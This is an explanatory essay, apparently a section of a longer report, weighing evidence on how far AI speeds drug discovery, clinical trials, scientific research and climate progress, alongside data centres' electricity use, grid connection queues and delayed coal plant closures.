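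BenevolentAI's skin cream for eczema, BEN-2293, had a similar result in 2023. In a 28-day trial with 91 adults, it was safe but did not relieve itching or inflammation. Both cases fit the idea that choosing the right biology is harder than designing an acceptable molecule. However, almost every drug tried for ALS has failed, so a failure there is weak evidence about AI in particular.

Schrödinger, an American software company that helped found Nimbus, stopped testing its leukaemia drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two deaths that investigators linked to the treatment. Schrödinger's methods, like those behind zasocitinib, are largely based on physics, so a tally that includes zasocitinib as a success for AI should also include SGR-2921 as a failure.

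### Whether any AI-discovered drug has reached patients

According to AIAIAI.FYI, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval in October 2026, and its tracker still listed none when the site last checked it on 18 November. The FDA's decision on zasocitinib is not due until 2027. Khairil and colleagues write that a limited number of AI-assisted medicines have reached the market, which can also be true because "AI-assisted" is a much looser description.

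Baricitinib, an arthritis drug from Eli Lilly, is the best case for an earlier success. In February 2020, researchers at BenevolentAI used the company's software to search for existing drugs that might help people with COVID-19 and proposed baricitinib. RECOVERY, a British trial, later tested it in more than 8,000 hospital patients. About 12 per cent of those who received it died, compared with 14 per cent of those who received only usual care. The FDA approved it for COVID-19 in 2022.

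Baricitinib would fit the broad definition that Jayatunga and colleagues used, which included old drugs that AI had matched to new diseases. Doctors were already trying other drugs that calm the immune system, so someone might have tested baricitinib without AI. But even a few months' head start can save many lives in a pandemic.

### Breast-cancer screening

The best-tested medical benefit of AI is outside drug discovery, in breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. A trial of about 106,000 women compared this practice with one in which AI first scored every mammogram for risk. One radiologist then examined most of the images, and two examined those with the highest scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for them.

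Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it. To calculate these rates, the researchers counted "interval cancers", which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result but before the next appointment, as cancers the screening had missed.

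| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Because the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have had nearly the same number of cancers, but doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Some of the extra 65 were probably cancers that would otherwise have appeared years later, and finding such cancers early is the purpose of screening. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have caused harm, and treating those women would not help them. Most of the improvement in the detection rate comes from these extra cancers, since the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers, a fall of 12 per cent that is small enough to be due to chance.

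The trial showed convincingly that AI-supported screening was at least as good as the usual method at avoiding missed cancers. About 1.5 per cent of women in each group had false alarms. The trial did not measure whether fewer women died, which would take many more years.

Radiologists also had about 48,000 fewer readings to do, a reduction of 44 per cent. Specialists are scarce in many countries, and here AI frees medical workers instead of competing for them. The trial began in April 2021 and used a specialised image-reading program, not a chatbot, so hospitals could have had this benefit without the later spending on general-purpose models.

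## Why faster discovery may not mean faster cures

The Swedish screening trial took nearly five years from the first mammogram to the final results, and much of that time was spent waiting to see which women developed cancer. Drug trials involve a similar wait, because researchers have to give patients the drug and see what happens. AI can shorten the laboratory work that comes before the trials. How much this helps patients depends on how much of the delay comes from laboratory work and how many of the resulting drugs work.

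### How much time AI can save

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to reach patients, with 5 years of laboratory work and then 7 years of human trials and regulatory review. If AI cuts the laboratory work to 18 months, about what Insilico needed to get from a target to a finished molecule, the drug arrives after 8.5 years. The laboratory work goes more than three times as fast, but patients wait only 29 per cent less. Even if AI did the laboratory work instantly, they would still wait 7 years. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to the time that part used to take.

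Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* that a new drug often costs more than a billion dollars, over half of it for clinical trials. Even if laboratory work were free, the total would fall by less than half.

Claims about AI's speed often leave out clinical trials. Channing and Ghosh (2025), in *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem*, write that Insilico's lung drug "was developed in under 18 months" at about a tenth of the usual cost. That drug, rentosertib, entered Phase 1 in 2021 and should have Phase 3 results in late 2029, after about eight years of human testing.

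In the earlier worked example, bringing forward treatments that prevent 1 per cent of deaths saved about 600,000 lives for each year gained. At that rate, gaining 3.5 years would still save 2.1 million lives, but that assumes the drugs work, and most don't.

### How many drugs survive the trials

According to rough FDA figures cited in *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (Almudevar and Almudevar, 2026), about 70 per cent of drugs pass Phase 1, 33 per cent of those pass Phase 2, and 25 to 30 per cent of those pass Phase 3. So about 6 of every 100 drugs that enter trials pass all three phases. The table shows what happens if AI improves only one stage. Its 87.5 per cent figure is the Phase 1 success rate in the first systematic count of AI-discovered drugs, where 21 of 24 passed.

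| Of 100 drugs entering trials | Reach Phase 2 | Reach Phase 3 | Pass all three | Phase 2 trials per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's rates | 70 | 23 | 6 | 11 |
| Phase 1 success raised to 87.5% | 88 | 29 | 8 | 11 |
| Phase 2 success doubled to 66% | 70 | 46 | 13 | 5.5 |

Even if every drug passed Phase 1, only about 9 in 100 would succeed. Better Phase 1 results also wouldn't lower the cost of later trials per successful drug, since companies would still run 11 Phase 2 trials for each success. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would halve that number.

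The FDA's Phase 3 figure looks low. Studies that follow individual drugs through development usually find that more than half pass Phase 3. Using that higher rate would roughly double the successes in every row, but the comparison between the rows would stay the same.

Success in Phase 2 depends mostly on the biology of the disease, so an AI that could predict which biological mechanisms matter in people would be far more useful than one that only designs molecules with better drug-like properties.

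### Eroom's law

Drug researchers have had faster tools before. Between 1950 and 2010 they gained machines that test compounds by the thousand, software that models molecules, and DNA sequencing, which fell in cost even faster than computing did. Over the same period, the number of new drugs the FDA approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of industry research fell roughly a hundredfold. Jack Scannell, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, and three co-authors named this trend Eroom's law in 2012. The name spells "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, which describes the steady improvement of computer chips.

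Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* quotes the 2012 paper's estimate that the number of drugs approved per dollar of R&D spending halved about every nine years, which amounts to a roughly hundredfold fall over sixty years. Scannell explains in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* that the FDA kept approving 20 to 30 drugs a year until about 2010, while companies spent more and more on each.

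Part of the decline is a result of earlier success. A drug works just as well after its patent expires, and it becomes cheap, so any new drug for the same condition has to beat it. Generic drugs made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90 per cent now. Patients lose little if nobody invents another ordinary antidepressant. But companies have moved towards diseases for which earlier research failed to find good treatments, such as advanced Alzheimer's and some cancers that have spread.

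Scannell thinks the main obstacle for these diseases is the lack of good laboratory models, meaning the cells, animals and computer programs that researchers use to predict whether a drug will work in people. A model has high "predictive validity" if it ranks drugs in the same order as tests in patients would. Animal models of bacterial infection did this well, which helped researchers develop antibiotics, but models of Alzheimer's do it badly.

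A made-up example shows why the quality of the screening model matters more than the number of drugs screened. Suppose 10 of 1,000 candidate drugs would work in patients, and a poor model passes 60 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad ones. It passes 6 good drugs and 297 bad ones, so a company that can afford 20 trials should expect 0.4 successes. If AI supplies 10,000 candidates of the same quality, the proportion of good drugs among those that pass stays the same, so the company should still expect 0.4 successes from 20 trials. But a better model, which passes 90 per cent of the good drugs and 5 per cent of the bad ones, would give about three successes from the original 1,000. A company that ranks its candidates and tests only the best would gain something from a longer list, but how much would depend on the accuracy of the ranking.

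The downward trend stopped around 2010, and approvals have since roughly doubled. Scannell credits modern genetics, which lets researchers match a disease mechanism to the patients who have it and build decent models, especially for rare diseases with a simple genetic cause. Each new drug therefore has fewer eligible patients, so counting approvals exaggerates the gain to public health. The improvement is also small compared with the earlier decline, but it suggests that researchers can reverse Eroom's law when they understand the biology better.

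Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect in the near term. AI learns from examples, and for the diseases that most need new drugs, those examples come from the same unreliable disease models. His newest sources date from 2022, so he was judging weaker AI than today's, but a stronger program would still learn the errors in misleading data.

He also explains why companies don't fix the models themselves. A company can patent a molecule, but once a trial has publicly shown that a mechanism works, competitors can use that knowledge for free. In 2018 around 1,500 cancer compounds were in human trials, and he writes that nearly everyone involved considered the models used to choose them inadequate. Private money therefore tends to go to chemistry, with or without AI. If a public agency cut research on disease models to pay for AI chemistry, it would be cutting the work that companies are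 least likely to replace.

### What AI has changed for working scientists

The best recent evidence on research speed is a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, reported in *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). They said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of that time back into research. Someone who does 40 hours' work in 33 is about a fifth more productive.

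Of the scientists surveyed, 41 per cent said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that nearly a quarter of the scientists named physical experiments or data collection as the constraint, and closer to a third in engineering and the physical sciences.

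Checking AI's output uses up some of the time it saves. Nearly nine in ten of those who saved time spent more than a tenth of that time checking, and almost half spent more than a quarter. People in health and life sciences reported the highest share, because checking an idea there often means running an experiment.

These are the scientists' own estimates, and nobody timed their work. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Most of the research team work for Google, which sells AI. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey did not measure the quality of the untested ideas, so a longer backlog could mean more missed discoveries or just more mediocre suggestions.

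Other AI companies report a similar pattern. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. According to the Korean summary *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), researchers used Claude mostly for data analysis and writing. They used it much less for generating ideas and collecting data, the tasks that researchers in a linked survey considered most important. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. In its survey, 98 per cent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but everyone surveyed had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for academics.

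The Anthropic economists also modelled possible future gains, which they present as scenarios, not forecasts. In statistics and computer science, today's AI could roughly double research output, and automating every non-physical step could raise it 15 or 16 times. If the steps of research happen one after another, a sixteenfold gain means physical work takes only about 6 per cent of research time in those fields. In a laboratory science where experiments take half the time, the same automation could at most double output. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

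AI has helped some fields more than others largely because their results are easier to check. AI solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026, and software can check a proof at almost no cost. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that programs can therefore generate huge numbers of mathematical candidates and keep the few that work, whereas each biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also calls the checking of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

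### Whether AI could slow science down

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, go further in a 2025 essay, *Could AI slow science?* The number of scientific papers grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by many measures progress has stayed level or slowed. They conclude that producing papers is not what limits progress, so using AI to write more of them is like adding lanes to a motorway when a tollbooth is causing the queue. More papers can even slow progress, because reviewers have more to read and good ideas are harder to notice.

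They also worry that prediction will replace understanding. Astronomers who believed that the Sun went round the Earth could keep improving their forecasts by adding more circles to the planets' paths, and AI might have let them do so for even longer. Channing and Ghosh describe a modern equivalent, a neural network that predicted planets' paths very accurately without learning Newton's laws. In medicine, this would matter if a program learned to predict results in mice and companies assumed its predictions also applied to people.

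Career incentives already have the same effect. The Biologist's *AI won't fix a broken system* argues that universities encourage safe projects that reliably yield papers, because they reward publications, grants and citations, which measure output rather than progress. In the Codreanu survey, about half of the scientists said AI had encouraged safer projects in their own work, although most also said it had made research agendas broader and more ambitious. The reports of safer projects are consistent with the earlier finding by Hao and colleagues that papers using AI cover a narrower range of topics.

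Narayanan and Kapoor's premise fits drug research well, since Eroom's law describes falling output per dollar even as the tools improved. They show how AI could slow science, but not that it has. The mathematical results are evidence against a general slowdown. The argument is more convincing for fields where checking is expensive, such as medicine, though even there AI could help with the checking by finding errors or choosing which experiments to run.

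One widely quoted study seemed to show that AI's gains carry over to the laboratory. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rogers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), claimed that after a company gave an AI tool to 1,018 scientists in its materials laboratory, they discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents. The Asia Business Daily's *Scientists Working with AI Say "Only the Fun Parts Were Taken Over"* reported the paper's other claim, that the scientists enjoyed their work less. In May 2025 MIT said that it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The figures are unreliable, although they still appear in older articles about AI and productivity.

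### AI in running trials

If trials are the bottleneck, AI might help most there, for instance by finding patients. Fang and colleagues cite research in which 30.1 per cent of randomised trials stopped early. Poor recruitment was the reason for 36.7 per cent of those, or about 11 per cent of the total. If software had found enough patients for every trial that stopped for this reason, about 81 per cent of all the trials would have finished instead of about 70.

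Fang and colleagues built TrialGPT 2.0, which reads a patient's notes and ranks the clinical trials that might suit them. On 288 past cases, it cut the time clinicians spent on screening by 55 per cent. The team then used it for six months alongside the specialists who review difficult cancer cases at a Chicago hospital. The number of patients for whom the specialists recommended at least one trial rose by 90.9 per cent, which must have been from 11 to 21 because there were only 27 patients.

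This is a promising result on a real bottleneck, but the study covers few patients and counts trial recommendations. A patient may still decline, live too far away or fail a later test. Fang and colleagues did not measure how many people joined a trial or whether any trial finished sooner.

AI can also read scans. In *The Framework That Survives Bad Models*, Chen, Ohlssen and colleagues (2025), who work for Novartis, tested this on X-rays from two Phase 3 trials of secukinumab, the company's drug for spinal inflammation. Two radiologists normally score every patient's images, and a further reading settles large disagreements. In one arrangement, AI replaced the second radiologist and its score counted towards the result. In the other, AI only checked the first radiologist, and a second radiologist read the images when the two disagreed.

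Chen and colleagues tested a deliberately useless model that gave random scores. When its scores counted towards the results, patients' average damage score was 18.9, almost double the true figure of about 10. When AI only checked the radiologist's scores, the results remained valid, and at worst the trial saved no work. With their real model, which was only moderately accurate, using AI only as a check reduced the human readings needed for the first trial by about 20 per cent.

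That saves money but hardly any time. The researchers were measuring how much patients' spines had worsened after two years, so the trial had to last two years however quickly anyone read the X-rays.

### AI-designed proteins and the choice of target

General-purpose AI models can now design proteins that attach to a chosen target, a common first step towards a protein-based drug. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, published in August 2026, reports that Claude designed proteins for 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22 and 35 per cent of the designs attached. Specialists have usually needed weeks or months per target to do this work. Some targets are much easier than others, so these rates may not hold for harder ones.

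These results weaken the complaint that chatbots do nothing for biology, but they do much less to shorten the wait for cures. A protein that attaches to its target in a test tube may still miss the right tissue, provoke the immune system or act on something that doesn't matter in the disease. Saving three months of design work shortens a 12-year project by 2 per cent. Software that runs whole searches has the same limitation. In *El Agente Fármaco*, Müller, Vakili and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent they built that chooses chemistry programs, runs them and proposes drug candidates. They tested it on computational tasks and warn that better methods do not automatically make drug development more efficient.

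Protein design could matter more as a way to study biology. If a laboratory can quickly make a protein to block any given target, it can block hundreds of targets in diseased human tissue and see which ones affect the disease. That would give AI the kind of data Scannell thinks it lacks.

Other systems suggest new uses for drugs. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman describes Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse that identified a candidate treatment for a leading cause of blindness. Robin took hours to do a literature search and analysis that would take a team weeks or months. Only a trial in patients can establish whether it chose the right biology.

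### Drugs that are easier to test

Amodei responds to the trial objection that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Statistics support this, because the number of patients a trial needs depends on δ, the drug's effect divided by the normal variation between patients. For a single group, Almudevar and Almudevar give the standard formula n = ((z_α + z_β) ÷ δ)², where z_α and z_β depend on the accepted risks of approving a useless drug and of missing a useful one. If those risks are 5 and 10 per cent respectively, n is about 8.6 ÷ δ². A comparison with a placebo group needs about four times as many patients in total.

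A trial of a weak drug, with an effect size (δ) of 0.2, needs about 860 patients. A trial of a drug twice as strong needs about 210, and one of a drug four times as strong needs about 54. Recruitment is often slow, so a powerful drug could shorten trials by years.

But the formula doesn't cover side effects. However well a drug works, a trial must treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Even a very effective drug to prevent Alzheimer's in healthy 60-year-olds would need years of follow-up, because the disease develops slowly. Confirming a doubling of the human lifespan, which Amodei hopes for, would take longer still.

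The COVID-19 vaccines, Amodei's example of speed, worked extremely well but still needed tens of thousands of volunteers because only a small share of people caught the disease during the trials. The vaccines were ready quickly partly because the virus was spreading fast and governments had paid for factories before the results came in. Amodei's reply also depends on AI finding drugs with large effects, which again requires choosing the right biology. If AI solves that problem, trials will get shorter and succeed more often, but no AI-discovered drug has yet shown that it can.

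### Changing the rules

Governments could also shorten trials without AI. RECOVERY, the British trial that tested baricitinib, compared several COVID-19 treatments at once in ordinary hospitals, with simple forms and a shared comparison group. It started in March 2020 and by June had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. If such reforms halved the 7 years of trials and review in the opening example, patients would get the drug 3.5 years sooner, the same gain as cutting the laboratory work to 18 months. The reforms would also speed up drugs developed without AI.

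Regulators could also accept weaker evidence. Almudevar and Almudevar, writing about research in general, argue that scientists should balance false alarms against missed discoveries instead of focusing only on false alarms. In the formula above, accepting a 10 per cent chance of passing a useless drug instead of 5 per cent would cut the number of patients needed by 23 per cent. But if 25 of every 100 drugs tested really worked, the number of useless ones approved would rise from about 4 to about 8. Regulators usually set a stricter limit than either of these, though the trade-off is the same.

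The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab shows the risk of judging a drug by a biological marker. The FDA approved it in 2021 because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain, which the agency thought reasonably likely to help patients, although its two large trials had disagreed about whether it slowed the disease. Few doctors prescribed it, and its maker, Biogen, dropped it in 2024. Simpler trials like RECOVERY carry less of this risk because they still measure what happens to patients. They need almost no AI chips, so they don't compete with data centres. But they need nurses, hospital time and regulators, and the FDA was laying off staff in 2025.

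## Electricity, emissions and conservation

Wind farms, electric-car chargers and data centres all need electricians, transformers and a connection to the grid. AI could therefore delay environmental progress even if no government or investor cut environmental spending. Drug trials, by contrast, rarely need the same staff or equipment as data centres.

### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17 per cent more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. One terawatt-hour supplies roughly 95,000 American homes for a year. Consumption by data centres built for AI rose by 50 per cent.

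In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, the IEA expects data centres' electricity use to reach about 1,000 TWh by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*). The projection comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario (Euronews, 2026, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*), which includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force. In April the IEA had projected 950 TWh, or about 3 per cent of the world's electricity.

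Data centres have a modest effect on electricity demand worldwide but a large one in some regions. The IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that they would cause roughly a tenth of the growth in world demand up to 2030, but nearly half of the growth in the United States. American demand hardly changed for many years, but the IEA's *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* forecasts growth of close to 2 per cent in 2026, led by data centres, air conditioning and industry.

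Kitson reports that the IEA expects data centres' carbon dioxide emissions to rise by 70 per cent by 2030 while their electricity use doubles, so each unit of electricity would cause about 15 per cent less carbon dioxide than now. By 2030 natural gas should supply around 60 per cent of data centres' electricity in the United States, coal nearly half in China, and renewables about 70 per cent in the European Union. In April the IEA projected that the sector would emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035, or 2 per cent of all emissions from electricity generation.

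The AI boom is therefore not the main reason the world is missing its climate goals. Evans (2026) reports in *IEA*, an article for the news site Carbon Brief, that the new outlook still has the world on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, and that its main scenarios have changed little since last year. Global carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, even though data centres' electricity use grew by 17 per cent that year.

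But the 350 million tonnes covers only emissions from the electricity that data centres use. If a data centre takes the last free capacity on a local grid and a bus company has to keep its diesel buses for another five years, the IEA's figure does not include the exhaust from those buses.

### Waiting for a grid connection

A large new user of electricity must ask the grid operator for a connection. If the nearby lines and substations can't carry the extra load, the operator has to build more, which can take years. Everyone behind that user in the queue may have to wait too.

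Britain's queue for grid connections grew from 41 gigawatts (GW) in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large power station. Anthony at GridteamAI (2026), in *Britain's data centre boom is a queue*, cites the energy regulator Ofgem's count of about 73 GW of data centres in the queue, across some 315 projects. Only about 2 GW of data centres are connected. Great Britain's peak demand is around 50 GW, so operators can't connect everyone who has applied.

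Many of these data centres will never be built, because developers often apply in several places and build in one. The queue is therefore a poor forecast of electricity demand, but an application for a data centre that nobody will build can still hold a place ahead of a factory that wants to replace its gas furnace with an electric one.

The best-documented delays are in housing. Marciniak reports that in West London, where data centres cluster along the M4 motorway, grid operators began warning some housing developers in 2022 that they might have to wait until 2037 for electricity. Data centres were only one cause, along with population growth and electric heating. In Ireland, data centres' share of electricity demand rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 22 per cent in 2024, and contracts already signed could raise it to 31 per cent by 2034. Irish regulators now require new data centres to provide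 enough generation or storage to match their maximum demand, and to develop additional renewable supply.

There is less evidence of data centres delaying clean-energy projects, but the emissions from such a delay can be estimated. If a data centre takes 100 megawatts of capacity that could have served heat pumps, each drawing 2 kilowatts on a cold evening, it delays heat pumps for 50,000 homes. Replacing a gas boiler with a heat pump cuts a British home's emissions by roughly 1.6 tonnes a year, so each year of delay adds about 80,000 tonnes. The data centre's own emissions on the British grid would be about 90,000 tonnes a year, so counting the delay would nearly double the emissions attributed to it.

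The calculation assumes that 50,000 households in one area were ready to buy heat pumps. All of Britain bought only about 100,000 in 2024, largely because they are expensive and installers are scarce. So in most places, grid capacity isn't yet what limits heat pump sales. It matters more for large single users, such as factories and bus depots.

### Turbines, transformers and clean-power contracts

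Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines among the constraints on how fast companies can build data centres, with waits measured in years. The IEA reports that turbine orders rose by 70 per cent in 2025. This evidence is hard to reconcile with Richard Murphy's claim on Tax Research UK that engineers and materials are not in short supply.

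Data centres are only partly to blame for the turbine shortage. Kauf attributes the surge in orders to rising electricity use in general and, in some regions, to data centres. Shortages also slow AI, which is one reason the IEA has barely raised its forecast for 2030 despite the enormous growth in spending.

Some American data-centre developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by building their own gas plants. Kauf counts 47 GW of such projects, active or proposed. The IEA's satellite images show that only about a fifth have begun clearing land or building. The IEA expects 15–27 GW to be running by 2030, mostly in the United States. A plant that can't draw on the grid needs spare machines for breakdowns and surges, so developers must install 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the data centre needs. A 100 MW data centre that leaves the queue may free a connection for someone else, but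 it needs 130–170 MW of generating equipment, which is already in short supply.

Technology companies are also the largest corporate buyers of renewable electricity under long-term contracts. Such a contract adds clean power if its guaranteed income lets a developer build a solar farm that banks would otherwise have refused to finance, but if the farm would have been built anyway, the contract only affects who gets credit for the power.

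Technology companies' nuclear contracts in the United States can add low-carbon power to the grid or divert existing supply from other customers. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island that had closed in 2019, so the deal should bring back 835 megawatts of low-carbon power. Amazon agreed in 2025 to buy up to 1,920 megawatts from the Susquehanna plant, which was already supplying the grid. Unless Susquehanna would otherwise have closed, other customers will have to replace that electricity, which in that region will often mean using gas.

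Spending on AI also funds some technology that the wider grid needs. The IEA expects data centres to install 20–25 GW of batteries by 2030 to smooth sudden swings in their demand, and reports that one operator has ordered a battery project with four times the energy capacity of the previous largest. If utilities pay owners to release stored power when demand peaks, those batteries could also help other customers.

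### Coal plants that stayed open

Several American utilities have postponed closing coal plants while demand from data centres has been rising. In 2022 Georgia Power planned to close a large coal unit at its Scherer plant by the end of 2028. In 2025 it expected far higher demand, mostly because of data centres, and state regulators let it keep the unit running until at least 2035.

An 800-megawatt coal unit that runs half the time produces about 3.5 TWh a year and emits about 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Running it for seven extra years would add about 25 million tonnes if wind, solar or nuclear power would have replaced it, or about 15 million tonnes if a gas plant would have, because gas emits roughly 40 per cent as much as coal per unit of electricity.

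The Omaha Public Power District in Nebraska planned to stop burning coal at its North Omaha plant in 2023 but postponed this until 2026. *The Washington Post* linked the decision to the electricity needs of nearby Google and Meta data centres. The utility blamed delays in connecting the replacement gas plants. Both explanations may be right, since slower growth in demand would have reduced the need for replacement power.

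Other coal plants have stayed open for reasons that have little to do with AI. In May 2025 the US Energy Department, under an administration that openly favours coal, ordered the Campbell plant in Michigan to keep running days before it was due to close. Boshell (2026), in *Is the Energy Crisis Accelerating the Clean Energy Transition?*, reports that worries about energy security are prolonging coal use in some countries. These worries grew sharply in 2026, when the Strait of Hormuz crisis disrupted oil and gas supplies. AI is therefore not to blame for every delayed closure, though its role in Georgia is fairly clear.

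Expensive electricity could also slow the switch to electric cars and heating. A study for Virginia's legislature, which Marciniak cites, found that data centres there were paying their full share of costs. But it estimated that the power plants and lines needed for future demand, along with higher energy prices, could add $14–37 a month to a typical household's bill. The IEA notes, however, that when a grid has spare capacity, higher demand can lower the price of each unit by spreading fixed costs over more sales.

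### The Stern estimate

*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) gives the most quoted estimate of AI's benefit for the climate: AI could cut greenhouse gas emissions by the equivalent of 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2035. Nicholas Stern is an economist at the London School of Economics who led a well-known British review of climate costs in 2006. Five of the study's eight authors work only for Systemiq, a sustainability consultancy.

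The researchers examined three industries: power, meat and dairy, and cars. For each, they compared its current path with one in which AI helps low-carbon products improve and spread faster.

| Sector | Cut by 2035 (billion tonnes a year) | How AI is meant to help |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 1.8 | gets more from wind and solar plants and fits them into the grid |
| Meat and dairy | 0.9–3.0 | makes substitutes cheaper and tastier |
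| Cars | 0.5–0.6 | speeds up electric cars and encourages sharing |
| Total | 3.2–5.4 | |

Food accounts for 2.1 billion of the 2.2 billion tonnes between the low and high totals. The United Nations' food agency estimates that livestock emit about 6.2 billion tonnes a year, so cutting 3 billion would mean replacing roughly half of the world's conventional meat and dairy by 2035. AI may help design a better plant-based burger, but people would still have to buy it, and American sales of plant-based meat have been falling since about 2021.

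The estimate is therefore mostly a forecast of how quickly people will adopt new products, with faster adoption credited to AI. Cheaper batteries, carbon taxes or subsidies could also speed up adoption, in which case AI would deserve only part of the credit. The study is more useful as a list of places where AI could help than as a prediction.

Even so, the Grantham Research Institute's *New study finds AI could reduce global emissions annually*, a summary from Stern's own institute, says the cuts would outweigh the emissions from all data centres and all uses of AI, including those that don't help the climate. Stern and colleagues put those emissions at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes a year. If they were 350 million tonnes, the IEA's figure, AI would offset them by delivering 11 per cent of the low estimate of the cuts. If they were 1.6 billion tonnes, it would have to deliver half.

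The IEA's own estimate is smaller. In 2025 it calculated that existing AI tools could cut energy emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 if companies adopted them widely, but it added that nothing then under way would bring about such adoption. In 2026 it estimated that AI could save more than 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3 per cent of the energy the world's consumers use, if companies overcome the barriers to adoption.

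Those savings may not lower total energy use, because AI could also make people richer. The IEA estimates that faster economic growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1 to 4 per cent in 2035, enough to cancel the savings in some scenarios. It expects energy policy and technology to affect demand much more than this extra growth. Oil and gas companies also use AI to find and extract more fuel.

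### What researchers have measured

The best evidence of a benefit from AI is in weather forecasting. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses a supercomputer to solve the equations of physics for each cell. DeepMind's GraphCast learned from 39 years of past weather. It uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead, and does this 40 times to reach ten days. In a 2023 paper in *Science*, its developers reported that it beat the leading European model on 90 per cent of 1,380 measures and produced a ten-day forecast in less than a minute on one chip.

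The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI model into daily use in February 2025. The Centre reported that it was up to 20 per cent better than physics-based models on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Such AI models still depend on physics-based ones, which produced their training data and supply the starting point for each forecast.

Grid operators keep gas plants partly running in case solar or wind output falls short, and better forecasts reduce the need for this. In 2019 Britain's grid operator and the Alan Turing Institute reported that machine learning had improved solar forecasts by a third. Google and DeepMind said the same year that predicting output 36 hours ahead had made 700 megawatts of American wind power about 20 per cent more valuable. But the comparison was with wind farms that made no advance commitments to the grid,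 and the increase in value to the seller doesn't show that emissions fell.

AI can also save energy in cooling. In 2016 DeepMind said its software had cut the energy used to cool Google's data centres by up to 40 per cent. That was about 15 per cent of the energy used for everything except computing and, because the data centres were already efficient, less than 2 per cent of the total. Later experiments by DeepMind and the building company Trane in two commercial buildings saved about 9 and 13 per cent of cooling energy. These smaller savings are more informative, because most buildings are more like offices than like Google's data centres.

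Google and American Airlines tested whether AI could help pilots avoid creating contrails, the heat-trapping white trails behind aircraft. Pilots on 70 flights changed altitude to avoid air where the software predicted contrails would form. Satellite images showed 54 per cent fewer contrails than on comparable flights, but the flights that changed altitude burned about 2 per cent more fuel. The trial was small and was run by the company that built the software, but it measured contrails from actual flights.

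### DeepMind's 2.2 million crystals

New materials could improve batteries and solar cells. In November 2023, DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 2.2 million new crystals. GNoME proposes arrangements of atoms and estimates their energy, and researchers check the promising ones with quantum physics calculations. A crystal counts as stable if no combination of other known materials made of the same atoms has lower energy. Otherwise, it would tend to break down into those materials.

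DeepMind's 2.2 million predicted structures were stable when compared with previously known materials, but only about 381,000 remained stable once the researchers also compared them with one another. DeepMind found that laboratories had independently made 736 of its predicted structures, which is good evidence that the predictions often describe real crystals.

The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained rare radioactive elements that no battery maker would use. They also argued that a compound shouldn't be called a material until someone has shown that it has a function.

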